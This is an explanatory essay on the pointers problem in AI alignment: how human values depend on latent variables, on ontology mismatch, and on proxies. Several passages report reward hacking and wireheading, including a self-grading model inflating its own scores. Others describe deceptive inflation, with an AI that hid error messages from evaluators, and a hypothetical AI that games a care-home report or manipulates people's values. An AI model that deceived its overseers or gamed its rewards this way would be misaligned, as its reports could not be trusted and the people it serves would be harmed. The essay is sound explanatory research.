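# The Pointers Problem: Specifying Human Values Through a Model's Latent Variables

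## What is the pointers problem?

The pointers problem is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. People care about many things that they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. To serve these values, an AI needs a specification of what "happy" refers to in the world, and no one has a general method for writing one.

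John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which gave the problem its present form, opens with an AI trying to learn what a person wants. The AI shows the person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of these worlds has a genocide in an obscure country. The person would much prefer the world without it, but nobody can inspect a whole world and the pictures mostly show other things, so the person ranks the two about the same. Occasionally a picture does show a mass grave, usually in a news broadcast because that is how most people would see one, and the person ranks that world low. The rankings now fit the simple rule that this person dislikes news of mass killings, which a world with killings but no reporters would fully satisfy.

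The person's rankings in this story do track what reached their eyes, so the AI made no statistical error, and nobody lied. Wentworth considers a fix in which the AI lists actions it could take and the person ranks them, but finds that this works only for an ideal reasoner. A real person cannot compute all the effects of an action, may have false beliefs about the effects they do compute, and may lack the concepts to understand the proposal, as someone from a premodern society would with genetic engineering.

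### The basic terms

A father whose daughter has moved abroad has a world model, an internal model he uses to predict and explain what he observes. For example, he expects her to be short-tempered in exam weeks and to sound tired when she has been working nights. The observables in this model are the variables he senses directly, such as the sound of her voice on the phone. Her happiness is a latent variable, which he infers from calls and photographs but never observes. Ordinary objects such as trees, rocks and cars are latent too, because, as Wentworth points out, we infer them from light and sound. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

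A world model's ontology is the set of things and properties it treats as existing. The father's model contains moods, friendships and homesickness. A physiologist's model of the same young woman might contain hormone levels and sleep cycles, and might predict her behaviour better even though no single item in it matches homesickness. An ontology mismatch occurs when two world models contain different latent variables.

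A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds the agent prefers. The father's function gives a higher number to a world in which his daughter is happy but forgets to call than to one in which she is miserable but calls every Sunday sounding cheerful. The function's input is her happiness, the latent variable, and the phone calls matter only as evidence of it.

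Now suppose he asks a friend abroad to look after her and, having no way to measure happiness, promises a small payment for every cheerful call she makes. The number of cheerful calls is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what he values. It is a decent proxy at first, since happy people tend to sound cheerful. Once money depends on it, the friend can coach the daughter before she calls, which raises the number without making her happier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stood for when it is optimized hard.

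A friend who secretly installed an app on the father's phone to brighten every voice would be interfering with the measurement itself, which alignment researchers call wireheading. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trace the word to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards like food. They treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the broader practice of exploiting a badly chosen measure.

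### Proxies in the training of language models

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict a very large body of text piece by piece, and its internal numbers are corrected slightly after its errors. Most of that text is by people and about people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the result as a predictive model that can simulate a wide range of personas, meaning characters based on the real and fictional people in the text. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further towards chosen behaviour, for instance by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Inside the network, each input produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a property that the network represents in those numbers, often as a direction. For example, the more an input has to do with trees, the further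 its activations might lie along one particular line.

In this kind of fine-tuning, people cannot rate every answer, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model to score well on those predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reward model only a proxy for human preference. It cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing harder against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the language model's score under a better one.

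The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines r\*(x, y) as how well output y really answers prompt x by the developers' standards, and r̃(x, y) as the reward that training uses instead. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ doesn't rank outputs in the same order as r\*, and the difference r\* − r̃ is the proxy gap. Early in training, a high r̃ goes along with real quality. Later, optimization reaches unfamiliar outputs that get a high r̃ because of superficial features rather than quality.

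*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures this in a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward scored surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 reward computations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The correlation between the two was also close to zero, so the model did not get worse as its score rose, but the score no longer reflected whether its answers were right.

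Africa and Ting tested wireheading by having two small language models do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade set the reward, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, received nearly the maximum reward of 1 on a summarizing task, though its accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Part of the inflation was overconfidence, since self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when they set it. On judging whether a film review was positive, where the right answer is clear, the inflation was only about 0.20 when self-grades set the reward. Giving oneself full marks is about the simplest form of tampering, and larger systems might resist it or do it more subtly.

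### The problem stated

In each of these experiments, the researchers had a second measure to serve as the truth. Nobody has such a measure for human values in general, and writing r\* assumes that there is something for it to represent. Wentworth acknowledges this about his own example. The complaint that the AI optimized the person's estimate of how good the world is, rather than how good it really is, makes sense only if there is a real value that the estimate can differ from.

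The killings plainly seem to be real events that happen or don't, whoever is watching. But some people value the happiness of ghosts. They want the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. What should an AI do for these people if there are no ghosts?

The pointers problem involves two intuitions that conflict, and both are hard to give up. The first is that people care about the actual state of the world, including parts of it they will never see. The second is that the things they care about are high-level items in their own world models, like humans and trees, and some of those items may not exist. The inputs to human values also can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

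Wentworth asks which quantities in the environment, or in some other model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's world model, if any do. He also asks what "correspond" would have to mean, precisely enough that an AI could take the answer as its objective. Until someone settles the second question, it is unclear even what would count as an AI having learned a person's values, because those values are a function whose inputs nobody has specified.

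The name comes from how latent variables seem from the inside. To the father, his daughter's happiness seems to be a fact in the world that his thoughts are about, rather than an entry in a model, so the variable feels like a pointer to something. The problem is to say what it points to. For a ghost or a perpetual motion machine, the answer is probably nothing. For a tree, the prospects look much better. Examining one tree yields information about others, so an alien with a very different world model could still notice the pattern. Wentworth insists that the conceptual difficulty lies in the pointing and would exist even for subjects with no moral content.

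### Containing values and locating them

A natural reply is that a capable enough AI will know what people value because it will be so good at predicting them. Wentworth discussed this idea three months earlier in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict any observation that involves their values, such as what they will buy or whom they will forgive. In one sense, it would contain those values completely, just as the people's own bodies do.

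But nothing in the simulation is labeled. To use "what these people value" as an optimization target, someone would have to specify which extremely complicated function of the molecules it is. Wentworth calls this missing piece the embedding of values in the model, and he uses "pointing to" values to mean specifying that embedding. Likewise, a molecular simulation of a forest contains all the information about its trees but has no variable called "tree". So even perfect predictive power does not by itself provide a pointer.

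The problem is easier in real neural networks than in the simulation, because many of them represent "tree" with a single feature, meaning one neuron or one direction in the activations. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. He had some hope that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple form. Researchers would still have to find the right feature, and he was less than confident that they would recognize it if they saw it, since they do not yet know what type of object they are looking for.

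A language model that discusses happiness fluently presumably has some internal variable for it. Developers would still need to know which variable it is, and whether it stands for happiness or for something that nearly always accompanies happiness. Getting the system to pursue happiness is a separate problem.

### Where the name came from

Wentworth took the name from Abram Demski, a researcher who had been writing about "stable pointers to value" for some years. The first post under that title dates from 2017 and appears in the references of *Embedded Agency*, a survey by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

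Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes a hypothetical AI meant to learn bridge-building from examples. The AI first learns a good physical model of the world, then a rule that picks out which situations in the model count as building a bridge. The intended rule fits the examples, but the rule "whatever the humans labelled as building a bridge" will always fit at least as well, because it describes where the labels came from. Adding counterexamples does not help, because humans label those too.

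Wentworth came to the question through economics. While reading about the theory of the firm in search of parallels to alignment, he was struck by how often people can't assign credit or blame because they can't tell what happened, even in hindsight. This led him to cases in which nobody can ever tell how good an outcome was. In his example, you pay someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would care a lot if they left your name off, but you might never find out.

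In his November 2020 essay, he called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment at that time. One reviewer judged the question important but not very novel, since de Blanc had already described a similar problem for a single agent that revises its own ontology. Zarncke's *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (2026) still lists the pointers problem as an open problem under value learning.

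### Five problems under one name

Readers took Wentworth's essay in different ways, and in January 2021 Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* tried to untangle them. Goodhart's law stands behind the whole list, because it implies that an approximately correct statement of human values is almost never good enough to optimize. Demski separates five problems:

1. Amplified values: people lack the processing power to evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate them better than people can.
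2. Compressed pointers: nobody can realistically hand a system the whole of human values, so a small amount of information has to direct it to learn the rest.
3. Identifiability: many different sets of values are consistent with what people do, and even unlimited data of that sort would not single out the correct one.
4. Ontology mismatch: an AI that somehow had a person's exact values might still be unable to act on them, because they refer to things that its own world model does not contain.
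5. Manipulation: an AI with the task of satisfying human values has an incentive to change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Demski reads Wentworth as writing mostly about ontology mismatch and partly about the amplified values problem. The example of the ghosts illustrates ontology mismatch, while the unseen genocide illustrates the amplified values problem.

Demski calls manipulation the hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, the AI seizes control of its own reward. A known remedy is to have the AI judge each plan by its current utility function rather than by the reward it expects to receive afterwards. This doesn't stop the AI from manipulating the people whose values it is trying to learn. Demski also acknowledges that the entire list assumes a strategy of getting human values into the machine, and thinks approaches that avoid modelling humans have received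 too little attention.

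## Why are human values functions of things nobody observes?

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth replaces the person with an idealized agent to make the problem precise. The agent is Bayesian, meaning that it holds probabilities and updates them correctly on evidence, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Real people fall well short of this, but if the difficulty appears even for such an agent, human irrationality can't be its source.

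### The agent and its causal graph

For example, a woman's brother might live in a care home on another continent. She can't visit, and everything she hears about him comes from the home's monthly report. Her world model contains his welfare (H), the report (R), and whatever influences them, such as the number of nurses. We can draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, such as from the number of nurses to H and from H to R. A network like this, with no loops and with probabilities for how each variable depends on its causes, is a causal graph. Wentworth writes X for all its variables together.

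To represent choice, researchers commonly add two kinds of node to such a graph. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes them as decision nodes, where the agent picks actions in light of its observations, and utility nodes, whose values determine its score. Wentworth's agent picks the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here u(X) is the utility of the world, and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure about, weighted by its own probabilities. The term do(A = a) means that the agent sets A to a, rather than discovers that A equals a. For example, learning that the report is good raises the sister's estimate of her brother's welfare, but bribing someone to write a good report doesn't, because the arrow runs from his welfare to the report. Her utility depends on H, so she expects no gain from the bribe.

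Almost any capable agent has latent variables in its model. The usual reason, given in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), is that the true state of an environment is generally hidden. But an agent needn't value those variables. *Math for AI safety* includes a utility that depends only on observations, and a sister with that utility would have a strong reason to pay the bribe.

### Utility the agent never computes

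A person's world model has to represent a world that contains the person, brain included, so it can't store a separate entry for everything. Wentworth's solution is lazy evaluation, a technique from programming. A computer can store the infinite list of even numbers as the rule "start at 2 and keep adding 2", and work out the 500th entry only when someone asks for it. A world model can likewise hold general rules about people and cities, which the agent expands into particular ones when a question requires it.

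Utility can be lazy too. Suppose the sister cares about everyone's welfare, with X_i standing for the welfare of person i, and

u(X) = f(X_1) + f(X_2) + f(X_3) + …

If a decision affects only X_3, the other terms are the same for every option and cancel in the comparison, so she needs to estimate only f(X_3). She can choose a care home for her brother without finding out how eight billion other people are doing. Wentworth's example is a random person in Mumbai. He values that person's happiness but never has to think about it, because nothing he does affects it in a way he could predict.

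The cancellation depends on the terms being separate. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* show how easily terms can overlap, using a choice between two flats. Scored on location, size and price, the small central flat gets −2 and the large suburban one gets 0. Adding "short commute" and "can get up later" to the list makes the central flat win by 0 to −2, though these mostly count the advantages of its location again. Some values don't separate at all. If the sister minded inequality, the worth of an improvement for one person would depend on how others were faring, so she could no longer ignore them. She could still use lazy evaluation, but she would need to look up more of the world for each decision.

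So a person can value things they have never estimated. They may also never find out how well their values were satisfied, as with the plaque sent out of the solar system. Wentworth's other example is someone who went missing ten years ago and who you hope is living happily somewhere. Economists and computer scientists often assume that people can find out how well their values were satisfied. The causal model in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) has a special variable for utility, and the paper says it is perhaps reasonable to suppose that the agent can determine its value whatever else she observes, though its results don't require this. The assumption is fair for a shopkeeper counting the day's takings, but the formula for expected utility doesn't require it, and it is false for most of what the sister cares about.

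Some readers of Wentworth's essay denied that people care about unobserved things for their own sake. They argued that we want a friend to be really happy because we usually discover pretence, and discovering it would upset us. This explains much ordinary behaviour, but not the hope about the missing person, whose fate we will never learn. A sceptic can reply that such hopes demand little of us and serve our self-image, and people do spend very little on distant strangers. Still, most people would refuse a pill that made them falsely believe their missing brother was safe, which is hard to explain if they value only their own impressions.

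### An AI that optimizes the estimate

Suppose the sister gives an AI control of a budget for her brother's care. For simplicity, her utility is 1 if he is well and 0 if he isn't, so her estimate of her utility is her probability that he is well. Before reading the report, she thinks he is equally likely to be well or not, and she knows the report has been right 90% of the time. A favourable report therefore raises her estimate to 0.9, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.1.

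The AI can hire nurses, in which case the brother is well with probability 0.8 and the report is as reliable as before. Or it can hire a manager who is very good at paperwork and cuts the nursing staff to pay for it. Then the brother is well with probability 0.3, but the report is favourable with probability 0.99.

With the nurses, a favourable report arrives either because he is well and the report is right or because he is unwell and it is wrong:

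0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Her estimate will then average 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69. With the manager it will average 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

| Action | Chance that he is well | Chance of a favourable report | Her average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nurses | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Hire the manager | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

An AI that maximizes her estimate hires the manager. The sister updated correctly on a report that is right 90% of the time, but she didn't know that the AI had broken the link between the report and her brother. If she had known which action the AI took and its actual effects, her estimates would have averaged 0.8 and 0.3, and the AI would have had no reason to prefer the manager.

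In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning based on people's comparisons of a model's outputs. They write J for how good the AI's behaviour really is on average, and J_obs for how good it looks to an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. If a given course of events always produces the same observations, training maximizes J_obs, even with unlimited comparisons. The two quantities are equal if the evaluator knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about its effects, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

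They also prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator isn't really the best, it must do at least one of two things compared with the best behaviour. It makes the evaluator overestimate the AI more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it sacrifices real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating the AI, which they call overjustification. In a small simulation, an AI had to install two pieces of software and could hide the error messages if the second installation failed. It learned to hide them whenever the simulated evaluator wasn't suspicious enough of an empty log, and its behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

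Real evaluators have made the same mistake even when nobody was deliberately hiding anything. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which an AI was meant to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People judging it from video sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré suggest interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed they saw. If we know that an evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, we can infer from their approval that they like grasping, and then reward real grasping.

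In their formalism, a person cares about a set of features, such as "the ball is grasped" or "the proof is correct", and gives each one a weight. For any course of events ξ, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is actually present. For any observation o, ε(o) lists how strongly the person believes each feature is present. The true value of ξ is the weighted sum of the entries in λ(ξ), while the person's feedback reflects the weighted sum of the entries in ε(o). The person may be unable to work out λ(ξ) even with full access to the facts, as when ξ contains a long proof they can't follow.

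This separates belief from reality cleanly, but it takes λ as given. That is harmless for a ball in a robot hand. For a brother's welfare, λ would have to specify how much welfare is present in any possible arrangement of the world, which is most of what Wentworth is asking for. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about, let alone a way to compute them.

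### Why ranking actions doesn't help

The AI went wrong because it aimed at the sister's opinion after the event, and it could influence the evidence she based that opinion on. If she ranked its possible actions beforehand, as in the fix Wentworth considers, the target would become E[u(X) | do(A = a)], where A is now the AI's action instead of hers. Doctoring the report would then no longer help the AI.

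But the expectation is still calculated from her beliefs, because u is defined only on the variables of her world model. Suppose she believes that her brother would be well with probability 0.85 under a manager with excellent inspection results, and with probability 0.8 if there were more nurses. She will sincerely rank the manager first. Her false belief about managers then causes the same harm as the doctored report did, and her brother is no better off.

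The AI could first explain the likely consequences to her. Her ranking would then depend on the explanation, which is another report the AI could shape to get a particular ranking.

Asking for an accurate world model raises a more basic difficulty. We usually call a model accurate when it predicts observations well, but the sister could forecast every monthly report correctly and be wrong about her brother throughout. She needs her model to be accurate about H, and if we don't yet know what H corresponds to outside her model, it isn't clear what that would mean.

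### Errors in the AI's model and errors in ours

Good predictions don't guarantee correct latent variables in machine learning either. Steinhardt discusses this problem in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, to which Wentworth was replying. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true pattern in the data. For example, when a straight line is fitted to the curve y = x², the best slope is 1 on data spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 5 on data spread evenly between 2 and 3. Collecting more points from the same range doesn't help, because the line has no "true" slope to find.

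In Steinhardt's other example, which involves a latent variable, a researcher tries to infer shoppers' utility functions from the drinks they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the weather. The fitted model might attribute the change in purchases to something else that varies with temperature. Its estimates of everybody's utility might become less certain, or it might make the utilities of different drinks more similar so that random noise can explain the switching. The model may still predict sales quite well, but the variable it labels "utility" need not match the shoppers' utility.

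Steinhardt proposes a stricter test, which requires a model to predict well in many situations that could have arisen as well as those in the data. The model would then have to get right any part of a person's utility function that would change their action in one of those situations. Steinhardt admits that it is less clear how to train for this, because we typically don't observe the situations that didn't arise.

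Steinhardt worries that the AI's model of the shopper is wrong. Wentworth thinks the problem goes deeper, because the inputs to human values are latent variables in the human's own model, which can also be wrong. The researcher can improve the AI's model by adding a column for temperature or replacing the line with a curve, but nobody can choose the concepts in the shopper's head. A medieval woman, for example, might have cared whether her brother's humours were in balance. Humours don't exist, so no improvement to the AI's model would turn up a real quantity that matches them. Developers could try to change her mind about medicine, but alignment is supposed to prevent AIs from editing people's concepts to make their values convenient.

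This leaves an AI with two bad options. It can plan with the sister's world model, which includes "welfare" but assumes that managers with good inspection results are good for her brother, and so predict as poorly as she does. Or it can plan with its own model, which might describe the brother in terms of medication, hormone levels and neural activity. Its predictions will be much better, but the model may have no variable for welfare that her utility function can take as input.

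An AI could have both a model of the care home and a model of the sister's beliefs about it. It could then predict what she would conclude from any evidence. But it still wouldn't know which states of the care home count as her brother being well. If it used her conclusions as the answer, it would hire the manager again. So the AI probably needs both models, but it also needs a rule for getting from one to the other.

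A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* thought that the dilemma looks worse than it is because Wentworth gives his agent a fixed world model. People learn, so it is better to model them as starting with many hypotheses about how the world works. In the reviewer's formalism, utility is defined on the states of a coarse model that never changes, and each detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to the coarse ones. To evaluate a detailed state, you apply ι and look up the utility of the result. The sister could then change her mind completely about medicine, or even physics, and still have a utility function that applies.

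The reviewer would give the AI the sister's prior (the probabilities she starts from) along with her utility function. The AI could still outperform her, because it would have other sources of data and a powerful computer. This seems to me the right kind of answer to the first half of the dilemma, since a learner's early mistakes needn't be permanent. This answer assumes that people have something like ι even for hypotheses they have never thought of, and that someone can discover it.

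### Do people have utility functions at all?

Wentworth's agent has one utility function over one set of variables, but psychologists and economists have long found that human choices violate the consistency conditions a utility function requires. Two critics of this account propose different replacements.

The first is shard theory, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, which treats values as influences on decisions, each activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates it with friendship. You see a friend smile, and your brain's reward centre responds. This strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, you have a lasting tendency to do friendly things in the right circumstances.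 This account doesn't include a number that your brain tries to maximize, so an AI wouldn't have to recover an exact function in which every small error could matter.

The second critic, Steiner, objects in *Goodhart* to the idea that each person has a single set of True Values for an AI to discover. Humans are physical systems, and to infer preferences from a physical system you have to choose a way of modelling it. Several models may fit the same person equally well but imply different values. There needn't be one true model that they all approximate, just as no fraction equals π, though 22/7 and 355/113 both come close. Steiner wants AIs to learn values without assuming a unique answer, to model people in ways they would approve of, and to avoid pushing the world into strange states where the reasonable models start to diverge.

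If Steiner is right, the column of true probabilities in the care home example depends on a questionable assumption, that there is always a fact about whether the brother is well. The conclusion about the manager still holds, because every reasonable model of the sister will agree that she doesn't want her brother neglected. But suppose the AI could keep him permanently sedated and content. There may be no settled answer to whether he would then be "well" in her sense, and without one there would be no true utility to compare her estimate with.

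Wentworth accepts that human values are probably a partial ordering, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. The sister might prefer that both her siblings be well rather than neither, yet have no preference about which one is well if only one can be. We can represent such an ordering with a committee of utility functions, where one outcome ranks above another only if every function ranks it higher. Each function still takes the siblings' welfare as its input, so each has the original problem.

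This reply answers the objection that human preferences are incomplete or in conflict. It is weaker against shard theory, because a tendency to tell jokes when a friend looks sad doesn't rank outcomes, even partially. But the tendency still involves friends and sadness, which are latent variables in a person's world model, so an AI that wanted to help would need to know what counts as a friend and what counts as sad. Shard theory may well reduce how precisely the AI has to know this, which would help because, under Goodhart's law, optimization can turn small errors into large ones.

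Steiner's proposal does not resolve the difficulty either. His list of unsolved problems for value learning includes how an AI could represent human preferences in a way that lets it compare them across ontologies.

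## What if a valued thing is missing from a better model of the world?

Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of keeping a room warm and define warmth by the motion of atoms. If the AI later adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic, and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states of the world count as warm. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one.

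### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters some state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The agent's utility function U is defined on the states of its old model, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities, and the new utility function is written U∘φ.

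To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which needn't be an exact inverse. Together the maps should let each model simulate the other. Suppose we take a state of O₁, translate it into O₀, use the old model to predict the result of moving left, and translate the prediction back. The translated prediction should be close to what O₁ predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should produce similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and uses a search program to look for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

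In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for square 4 and 0 for the others. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The program found this map:

| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
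| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which seems correct. Its old goal could also be read, less naturally, as the fourth square from the left, but the view from there no longer matches.

The choice of map is arbitrary for the middle square. If the agent had wanted to stand in old square 2, new square 2 would be worth 1 and new square 3, the middle one, about 0.5. The 0.5 comes only from how closely the middle square resembles each of its neighbours, not from anything in the original goal. If we translate the middle square into the old model and back, we get the middle square again only about 28% of the time. The program also found several different solutions that no small change could improve, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large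 models.

The method would do worse in a circular corridor of four squares that all look alike, where the agent cares about one of them. If the agent switches to a new model of the same circle, four different maps from the old model to the new one preserve every move and observation, and each puts the valued square in a different place. De Blanc requires that the labels on the states make no difference, so the method can't determine which map to use. It also can't locate any valued fact that never affects what the agent observes, such as whether your name is still on a plaque that has left the solar system.

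### Ghosts

Wentworth's question about ghosts can look like a trick, because if there are no ghosts, then no ghost is unhappy and the AI has nothing to do. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski gives an example in which more depends on the ghosts. A woman tries, like almost everyone she knows, to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy. When she explains why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, she always mentions the ghosts. Then she learns that there aren't any. The Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* gives a corresponding real case, in which a believer loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense.

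Even this is not a serious problem if the woman knows how her preferences would change if she learned that there are no ghosts. Perhaps she would stop leaving out food for the dead but still tell the truth and look after her family. Then her preferences already cover worlds without ghosts, even if she explains them by referring to ghosts. An AI that had learned those preferences could apply them without finding anything that corresponds to a ghost.

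The difficulty arises when she doesn't trust her own update. She might keep her values and drop only her explanations for them. She might drop every value she had justified by appealing to ghosts, which would leave her with physical pleasure, beauty and some dancing, but little concern for truth or family. Or she might try to separate what she would have valued anyway from what the belief in ghosts had distorted.

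An AI could perhaps predict which of these she would do, but the prediction wouldn't settle what she values. If she learned she was going to become indifferent to her family, she might want the AI to prevent the change rather than respect it. Demski thinks she needs philosophical help to work out how to update, and calls this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

A shard theorist objected that few people have values like this. Someone who has cared for her children for years will keep protecting them after she stops believing in ghosts, because most of what drives her never involved ghosts. The objection is probably right about most people. But the example illustrates a wider worry: very few of the things people value are basic items in physics, so an AI might predict the world extremely well using quite different concepts.

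### Depression

Unlike ghosts, depression corresponds to something in the better model. Suppose the brother in the care home sleeps badly, feels tired, avoids people, eats little and is in low spirits. His sister attributes all five symptoms to one hidden cause, which she calls depression. According to Demski, many psychologists think depression is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another. Bad sleep makes him tired, tiredness keeps him in his room, being alone lowers his spirits, and low spirits keep him awake.

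The sister's model is a good practical tool. Linking every pair of five symptoms takes ten connections, while linking each symptom to a single hidden cause takes five. We tend to prefer models with latent variables when they are simpler or quicker to use and fit the data at least as well. Demski suspects that similar criteria shaped the brain's evolution.

But the sister's model also treats her brother's depression as something separate from his symptoms, so he could in principle lose all five and still be depressed. The other model contains only the symptoms and the links between them.

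Suppose an AI has the more detailed model, and the sister asks it to end her brother's depression. It may know which link is easiest to break, so it should be able to help more than she can. But its model has no variable for depression. It could aim to convince her that he has recovered, which repeats the mistake of hiring the manager. Or it could plan with her model, but then it wouldn't use what it knows about the links.

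### Translation or trust

Wentworth thinks of the two models as languages and looks for the most faithful translation between them. The AI would find the function of its own variables that best matches "depression", perhaps some combination of the symptoms and the links between them, and try to reduce that. He expects this to work for most of what people care about. A later theorem gives conditions that guarantee a translation, though researchers disagree about how different AI ontologies will be from human ones.

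Wentworth accepts that translation fails outright for ghosts. He wants the method to return an error in such cases rather than an incorrect answer, but he sees no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

The translation has to be right, or at least report an error, in almost every future the AI could bring about, including futures nobody has imagined. A capable AI would search an enormous number of possible futures for the one with the highest translated utility. If the translation assigned a very high utility to even one terrible future, the AI might well find it.

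Demski thinks the translation view is close but not quite right. One objection is that the best available translation may be bad. A method that always returns the closest match will return something even for ghosts, perhaps the feelings of people who talk about them, and the AI will then optimize that. Demski would prefer the AI to fail gracefully, and would like this to follow from how we define its target rather than from an extra rule.

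The other objection is that the person may have no reason to want a translation. Demski imagines an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. Even if it had your exact utility function, you would have no reason to trust its plans, because they would combine your goals with beliefs you reject.

Demski's own proposal starts from what people believe about the AI. Let D be a variable in the sister's model for how depressed her brother really is, and let A be the AI's estimate of D. She can't observe D, but she can have beliefs about how well A tracks it. Demski proposes that the AI should pursue her values using models in which, according to her beliefs, A and D are robustly correlated. A correlation between A and her own estimate of D would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling her.

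She may also believe that A tracks D better than S does. Demski compares the AI to a psychiatrist who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most of us would trust the psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is over our own, even if we couldn't follow the theory. So the sister could rely on the AI's model without understanding it, even if no one has found her single hidden cause in it.

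If no model tracks what a person cares about, Demski would have the AI learn how people think they ought to revise their concepts, rather than fall back on the closest substitute. That might mean dropping a concept such as "depression" and restating the person's values in other terms. This seems better than optimizing a bad match, but it isn't yet a procedure the AI could follow.

The criterion can also go wrong when the person has false beliefs about what indicates the state of the things they value. The woman in the ghost example might be sure that the village medium knows how her ancestors feel, so an AI that relied on her beliefs would consult the medium. Demski answers that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection rather than the ones they currently have. That would probably rule out the medium, but someone would first have to formalize "on reflection".

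### A model that never changes

Reviewer Vanessa Kosoy avoids translating between rival models by defining utility on a fixed coarse model and giving each detailed hypothesis a map ι to it. The coarse model is deliberately vague. For each state and action, it allows a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one. Every hypothesis the agent can consider refines the coarse model, so its map ι must be consistent with what the coarse model permits.

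For depression, the coarse states might be "depressed" and "well". The agent's hypotheses could differ on every underlying detail, including whether depression has a single cause, but each would include a rule for which detailed states count as "depressed".

Kosoy's agent considers only hypotheses that have a translation, so it never faces a missing one. This works well for ghosts if the coarse model has a state for "there are no ghosts". If it doesn't, every hypothesis must contain ghosts, and the agent has to explain their apparent absence in some other way, for instance by supposing that they are hiding.

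Two hypotheses could also make identical predictions but have different maps ι. The agent would then never find out which was right, even with a better learning algorithm. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* includes an example, again the circular corridor, in which the agent can't learn from its observations which of two hypotheses is correct, even though no action has irreversible effects.

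### Rescuing the utility function

In the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to be made of Y, then by default we should feel about Y as we felt about X. His example is people who value warmth, and who want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. If physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, he thinks these people should go on valuing warmth, now that they know what it consists of, rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth.

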